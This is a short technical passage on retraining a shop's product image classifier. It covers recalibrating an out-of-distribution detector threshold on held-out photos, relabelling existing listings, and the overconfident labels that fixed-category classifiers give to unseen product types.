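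Retraining changes the logits and the feature vectors, so the old detector threshold no longer accepts 95% of known products. The shop has to reset the threshold using photographs it kept out of training, and then run the new classifier on its existing listings to move the smart glasses out of the phone section. The new classifier still has a fixed list of categories, so if a seller uploads a virtual-reality headset the following week, the classifier may well label it "smart glasses" with 98% confidence.
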